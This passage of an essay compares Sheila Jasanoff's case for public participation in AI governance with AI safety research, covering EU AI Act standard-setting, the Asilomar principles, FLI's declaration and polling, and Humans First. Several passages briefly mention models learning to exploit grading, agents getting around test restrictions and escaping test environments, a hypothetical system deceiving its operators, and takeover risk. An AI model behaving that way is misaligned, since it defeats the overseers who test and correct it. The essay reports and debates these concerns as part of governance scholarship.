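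Two speakers offered alternatives to leaving the matter to technical experts. The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, reported that Congressman Ted Lieu described a bill to stop AI from launching a nuclear weapon by itself. Lieu had named a pathway to catastrophe, and a law to block it, at Jasanoff's conference several months before she complained on the podcast that people rarely named such pathways. John Lopez of the Writers Guild of America pointed to the guild's 2023 strike as an example of how grassroots organising could regulate AI. Collective bargaining gives workers a say without requiring them to dispute a risk estimate, but it does much less for people who have no union.

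On 30 April 2024 the programme and a student group held a follow-up event, where Jasanoff sat on a panel about AI and human flourishing. In their abstract, in the Harvard STS Program's *AI & Democracy Symposium* (2024), the organisers write of confronting "the possible risks of AI" through more democratic and international forms of organisation. The programme evidently accepts the word "risk" but wants more people to take part in deciding what to do. The Harvard STS Program's *2025 Newsletter* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Jasanoff moderated the discussion of "Who Elected Big Tech?", a lecture by Allison Stanger of Middlebury College on how technology companies gained political control without the usual constitutional accountability.

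The Harvard STS Program's most combative text, *The Future Must Be Human* (2026), announced a town hall on 11 March 2026 as part of a new movement named Humans First. It asked why people accept AI companies' projections as inevitable and how "a handful of billionaires in Silicon Valley" came to define progress. The announcement lists no speakers, so it is evidence of the programme's position but not necessarily of Jasanoff's.

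### Seven questions for an experts-only process

Jasanoff does not want the public to vote on every technical matter. In the August 2026 interview with Harvard Magazine, she said that people may be content to let physicists settle among themselves whether they have discovered a new particle, but may want more public involvement and transparency in the prevention of infectious disease. She proposed seven questions for finding the right balance between an experts-only process and a referendum. They extend the list in her Holberg lecture, adding, among other things, who set the question and how disagreements end.

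The technical standards for the EU's AI Act are a useful test case for Jasanoff's critique, although this application of it is not hers. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and risk management, and the standards turn them into detailed instructions. If a program that screens job applications wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women, a standard could require the developer to measure the gap, document it, or keep it below a limit. Statisticians can estimate the gap, but deciding whether four percentage points is acceptable requires a judgment about fairness.

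*From Technocracy to Democracy*, a 2026 paper by Unver, a legal scholar at the University of Hertfordshire, examines how Europe produces these standards. His findings answer most of the seven questions, and the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation helps with the rest.

1. Who posed the questions for the experts? The European Commission did, in a formal request of May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Legislators were still negotiating the Act at the time. They later settled its general requirements, so elected politicians did decide which subjects the standards should cover.
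2. Who claims expert knowledge? Industry representatives and technical specialists typically dominate the work. Civil society groups take part unevenly, often because they lack the money, and the people whom the systems affect have little presence.
3. Based on what authority? The standards are formally voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following them complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. This gives unelected specialists considerable power over what the law means in practice.
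4. Using what evidence? According to Unver, discussion tends to concentrate on technical feasibility and market needs, and the standards express values through checklists, risk metrics and documentation. A rejected applicant's account of being screened by software does not fit easily into any of these.
5. Subject to what oversight or criticism? The Commission checks a finished standard against its request before giving it legal effect. Unver still finds that the decisions fall largely outside the usual channels of democratic accountability.
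6. With what openings for opposing views? National standards bodies collect comments on drafts, and the 2012 regulation requires the European organisations to help consumer and social groups take part. A member state or the European Parliament can also make a formal objection. An individual job applicant cannot.
7. With what mechanisms for settling disagreements? National standards bodies vote on the text. After a formal objection, the Commission consults and then decides whether the standard should keep its legal effect.

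The procedure therefore has more checks than a closed meeting of experts, and elected bodies can intervene. But whoever formally objects to a standard has to show that it falls short of the Act's requirements. Someone who thinks software should not rank job applicants at all would have to persuade legislators to change the Act. Critics of genetically modified crops were in a similar position at the WTO.

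Unver also credits standards with making the law more predictable and easier to apply across borders. The Act provides other forms of scrutiny, including assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights, but he considers these too administrative to allow much public deliberation. In the hiring example, specialists would still have to measure the gap between men and women, but the case for including applicants and employers is strongest when someone has to decide how large a gap to allow.

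The work has gone slowly, and several core standards were late. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were originally due to apply in August 2026. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendment delays the rules while companies can go on selling the software, which is not the kind of slowness that Jasanoff recommended in Chicago.

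## Where Jasanoff and AI safety researchers differ

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Many of them distrust the large AI companies as much as Jasanoff does, and some also want development to slow down. Jasanoff has said little about their work directly, but her older arguments about risk and her remarks on AI imply a position on each question in the table.

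| Question | Jasanoff | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | A few companies and experts decide what AI is for before the public can debate it | Advanced AI could escape human control or help people cause mass harm |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Experts on technical facts, and citizens on which questions to ask and which purposes to serve | Mainly people who can test and study AI systems |
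| What evidence is needed before acting? | A community may refuse a technology without proving it dangerous | Incomplete evidence can be enough if the harm would be irreversible, but they disagree about how much |
| What should be done? | Discuss purposes first, slow down and pay for monitoring | Test models, add safeguards and study control; some want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people |

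Losing control of an AI system and deploying one without public consent are separate problems. If an elected parliament commissioned a powerful AI system after years of public debate and the system then deceived its operators, safety researchers would be alarmed, even though the process had met most of Jasanoff's demands. If a company built a perfectly obedient system and used it to reorganise a country's schools without asking anyone, Jasanoff would have more to object to than safety researchers would.

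Some safety researchers think the danger from AI is close. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". As Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

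Finding out whether a model does this requires access to the model and skill in running experiments, so safety researchers give most weight to people who have both. They often see the public's role as hearing the results. Jeffrey Ladish, who launched the nonprofit Palisade Research, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the field needed people to explain its findings "to the rest of the world". Jasanoff would also leave the experiments to experts, but she wants other people to help decide what the experts should look for and what AI should be used for.

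The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. Experts disagreed widely about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but took it seriously because it would be so severe. These experts were all arguing about danger, whereas Jasanoff's principle of epistemic subsidiarity also lets a community refuse a technology it considers safe but does not want.

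Safety researchers also disagree about remedies. METR's template for company safety frameworks assumes that development will continue within limits, while the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wants to prohibit superintelligence for now. An older dispute concerns who should be in charge. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if some future invention would destroy civilisation by default, stronger surveillance and global governance would be among the few workable protections, though he conceded that they might not be desirable overall. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, replied from within the same field that this view of governance was too narrow. Her argument, which is closer to Jasanoff's view than to Bostrom's, was that research culture, professional training and shared norms also steer technology,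 and that social and scientific influences mix at every stage.

### Two studies of the safety debate

Jasanoff argues that experts narrow the debate and present their values as findings. Other scholars have tested parts of this argument in two studies of what AI safety groups and academics have written.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar, which produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) compares FLI's documents with the history of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. It concludes that the 2017 process promoted longtermism (the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority), restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control over AI governance.

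The point about public engagement has the best evidence. People outside the conference could read the principles and watch the talks, but they had no say in the agenda. Blue and Hogan name several prominent critics of the AI industry, including Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, who neither attended nor signed. They also describe a workshop held 25 years after the first Asilomar meetings, where participants, many of whom had organised those meetings, agreed that the model no longer worked. Views had become polarised, and commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to govern themselves. FLI still revived the model for AI, a field with much more corporate money.

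The other two conclusions depend more on interpretation. Blue and Hogan write that much of the conference dealt with matters such as circumventing regulation, but the session description they quote is about making laws and treaties fairer and helping them keep pace with AI. Some of the principles concern personal data and the sharing of benefits, which are not distant problems. Blue and Hogan also need to reconcile their claim about industry control with the open letter of March 2023, in which FLI asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. They themselves say that such a pause conflicts with the companies' pursuit of profit. Their criticism is better supported when they point out that, under the letter's proposal, AI laboratories and experts would use the pause to write safety protocols, while society would get "a chance to adapt". Because they worked from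 documents and interviewed nobody, they cannot show what the organisers intended or how far the principles influenced lawmakers.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI, the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 items. After they removed 45 duplicates and the items that did not meet their criteria, 81 papers remained. At least two of the three authors read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

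They found that many papers defined AI by comparing it with humans, and a considerable share referred to consciousness, sentience or similar qualities. The papers very often calculated probabilities and dates, but almost none discussed the chips, investment, institutions or politics that any powerful AI would depend on. A few papers dissented, including one by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that slower hardware improvement and physical limits make runaway growth in machine intelligence doubtful.

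The finding that most supports Jasanoff, based on a close reading of the papers, is that they lack discussion of money and infrastructure. An author who describes AI as developing by itself leaves out the people who choose to fund and build it. However, the review reports its results as "many" or "few" without counts, so it is hard to tell how common each habit is. The authors also argue that numerical forecasts carry an "aura of perceived objectivity" and turn writers into experts. Jasanoff has made much the same complaint about risk models, but the review did not test how readers respond to such numbers.

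The study's design does not support its boldest conclusion, that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritise. A danger can be real even if the papers arguing for it are weak. The authors acknowledge that their databases leave out part of the field and that much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries. Their search also predates the evidence of the past two years.

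### Whether the dangers are still vague

Given this newer evidence, Jasanoff's 2024 remark that the threat from AI was "inexplicit" is out of date as a description of the debate in late 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how a race between companies and countries could end in loss of control. Christiano's warning also describes a mechanism that researchers can test. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly got around restrictions during tests and acted on outside computer systems, as METR's August investigation and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) document.

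The best reply on her behalf is that the incidents confirm only the early steps of the pathway. An agent's escape from a test environment does not show that it could hold on to power while governments and companies tried to stop it, and researchers still disagree about whether the later steps are likely. Neither a detailed pathway nor incident reports can settle who should pay to block that pathway, or whether anyone should be building the system. Jasanoff raised both questions in the same conversation.

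The original remark is also difficult to reconcile with Jasanoff's 2003 argument that predictive methods tend to neglect hard-to-specify risks. Loss of control was such a risk for years, so her earlier work gives safety researchers a good defence for having raised the alarm while their scenarios were still sketchy.

### Estimating a danger and accepting it

Safety researchers can also object that the likelihood of a disaster does not depend on who assesses it. If a model will deceive its operators once it is powerful enough, a citizens' panel that thinks otherwise is wrong. Wider participation can make the model safer only if it leads someone to change the model or how people use it.

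Jasanoff's side can accept this and still insist that estimating a risk is different from deciding whether to take it. Suppose researchers agree that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill one million people, an average of 100 deaths, and that the model would save 500 lives through better medicine. Someone who compares the averages would release it. Someone else might refuse because they think no medical benefit justifies any avoidable chance of killing a million people, or because the people at risk never consented. Both accept the same figures, and expertise in AI does not make either of them right.

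The separation works less well when researchers have no agreed definition of the disaster and no past cases to count. Before they can estimate the chance of losing control of AI, they have to decide what counts as losing control, what period to consider, and how well to assume governments will respond. Researchers can also mix a threshold in with their estimates, although a threshold is chosen rather than measured, like the limit for the solvent in drinking water. Alexey Turchin, an author in the review by Bareis and colleagues, proposed setting the acceptable level of AI risk at a 5% cumulative probability that someone creates powerful AI within a given period.

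These choices change what researchers estimate. As in the dispute with Collins and Evans, people can help choose what to estimate even if they lack the knowledge to improve the estimate itself. A team that estimates only the chance of a takeover will learn nothing about job applicants whom software wrongly rejects, however good its methods are. Bareis and colleagues go further and argue that extreme scenarios draw attention and money away from present harms, which may be true, though they did not measure this effect.

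### Whether there is time to deliberate

If Christiano is right about the next three years, a long public debate could end after the disaster it was meant to prevent. Jasanoff would presumably answer that the speed of AI development is a choice, which is why she recommends "deliberate slowness". A slower pace would give the public time to discuss what AI is for and safety researchers time to work on control.

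But governments would first have to slow the companies down. They would need to act quickly and probably together, before the wider debate had got very far, and they would have to rely heavily on expert warnings about catastrophic risk. In the short run, then, Jasanoff's remedy may depend on the kind of expert judgment she wants to open to wider debate.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, offers a way to start sooner. Her 2026 article criticises *AI 2027* for treating the public as people whom elites must protect, without asking what they want from AI. She proposes a global consultation in three tiers, with each tier able to correct the one before:

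1. AI models ask very large numbers of people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", and what it should never do. The models then help to draft a statement of widely shared principles, which could be ready within months.
2. Participants discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. They check the reasons that the models gave and replace recommendations that do not hold up.
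3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

Landemore points out that companies have already tried parts of this. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in a single week, which shows how fast a company can collect answers, but the participants did not talk to each other. In 2022 Meta organised small-group online discussions about harassment in virtual reality among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, which shows that people can deliberate online in large numbers. Neither exercise is evidence that a company would give up a profitable product because the public asked it to.

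Landemore also acknowledges that the people who use chatbots may not represent humanity, and that the models that summarise their answers have biases of their own. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. The final text would also have no legal force. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades.

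Her opening questions are close to the ones Jasanoff would ask, and "if anything" allows for refusal. By Jasanoff's standards, the weak point is that the first tier would run on the platforms of the companies whose power is under discussion. The later tiers would correct this, but they are slow. If a crisis came early, governments would have only the interim draft, which would be better than no public guidance but easy for a company or a government to dismiss.

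### The search for public support

Jasanoff's programme and AI safety campaigners have been in contact since at least 2023. That December, the Harvard STS Program put Max Tegmark, FLI's president, on a panel about social movements at the Harvard conference on AI and democracy. The other panellists included Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning to ban landmines, and David Hogg of the gun-control movement March for Our Lives. In 2017, FLI had gathered mainly AI researchers, entrepreneurs and other experts to write its principles.

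FLI has since moved further in this direction. On 4 March 2026 it announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has 33 principles on topics including human control, concentration of power and corporate accountability. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that participants wrote the text at several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, faith groups, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Bengio and other AI researchers. Whittaker also endorsed it, after Blue and Hogan had noted her absence from the 2017 principles.

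The declaration covers narrower harms as well as catastrophic risk. It calls for labelling bots and protecting children from manipulative chatbots. It would also prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Jasanoff's arguments would support the requirement for public backing, because a finding of safety would then not be enough.

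To show that the public agrees, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 69% supported the prohibition on superintelligence and 9% opposed it. Respondents also chose between two general visions of AI. Eighty percent preferred the one that combined human control with privacy, child protection and corporate accountability, while 10% preferred the one that offered fast progress and light regulation and left markets to decide what works.

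Sampling error cannot explain margins this large, and majorities of both Trump and Harris voters chose the first vision. Still, FLI wrote the options, and someone who wanted both strict protection for children and rapid progress in medical AI had no matching choice. The poll also did not measure how much cost or delay people would accept. It shows that FLI's principles are popular, but the public did not decide what those principles should be. FLI also planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states. A campaign can win support for a policy quickly, but the policy is one that others have already worked out.

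### Humans First

Humans First, one of the declaration's endorsers, links the safety movement to Jasanoff's programme more directly. It grew out of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2026 Humans First was holding town halls for people of all political views. Spitfire News attended one in a New York church, where more than fifty people discussed jobs, surveillance and chatbots that flatter their users, and organisers warned that AI might kill everyone.

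The alliance did not last, and in April the group relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who helped organise the rally of 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner that left and right worked too differently to share an organisation (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Some Trump supporters suspect the group is a front for wealthy donors, because the Center for AI Safety received early funding from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz financed. Kremer denies taking any money from him.

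In May, more than 60 Trump allies signed a conservative AI safety group's letter asking the president to require approval of potentially dangerous AI systems before release. The letter, quoted in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), objects to "unelected elites" who experiment on the public without accountability. The complaint resembles Jasanoff's, but the group's later "America First AI Policy" platform has a nationalist purpose that her work does not share. Gold (2026) reported on the platform in October in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.

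The clearest link to Harvard is the town hall that the Harvard STS Program advertised in March as part of the movement. Another probable link is Jeremy Ornstein, formerly of the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign, whom the Washington Examiner names as an organiser of the New York meeting. A Harvard student of that name and background appeared on a panel about the university's future in April 2024, according to the STS Program's *Conferences, Workshops, and Panels*. Neither link shows that Jasanoff supports Humans First, and the Harvard town hall took place before the group became conservative.
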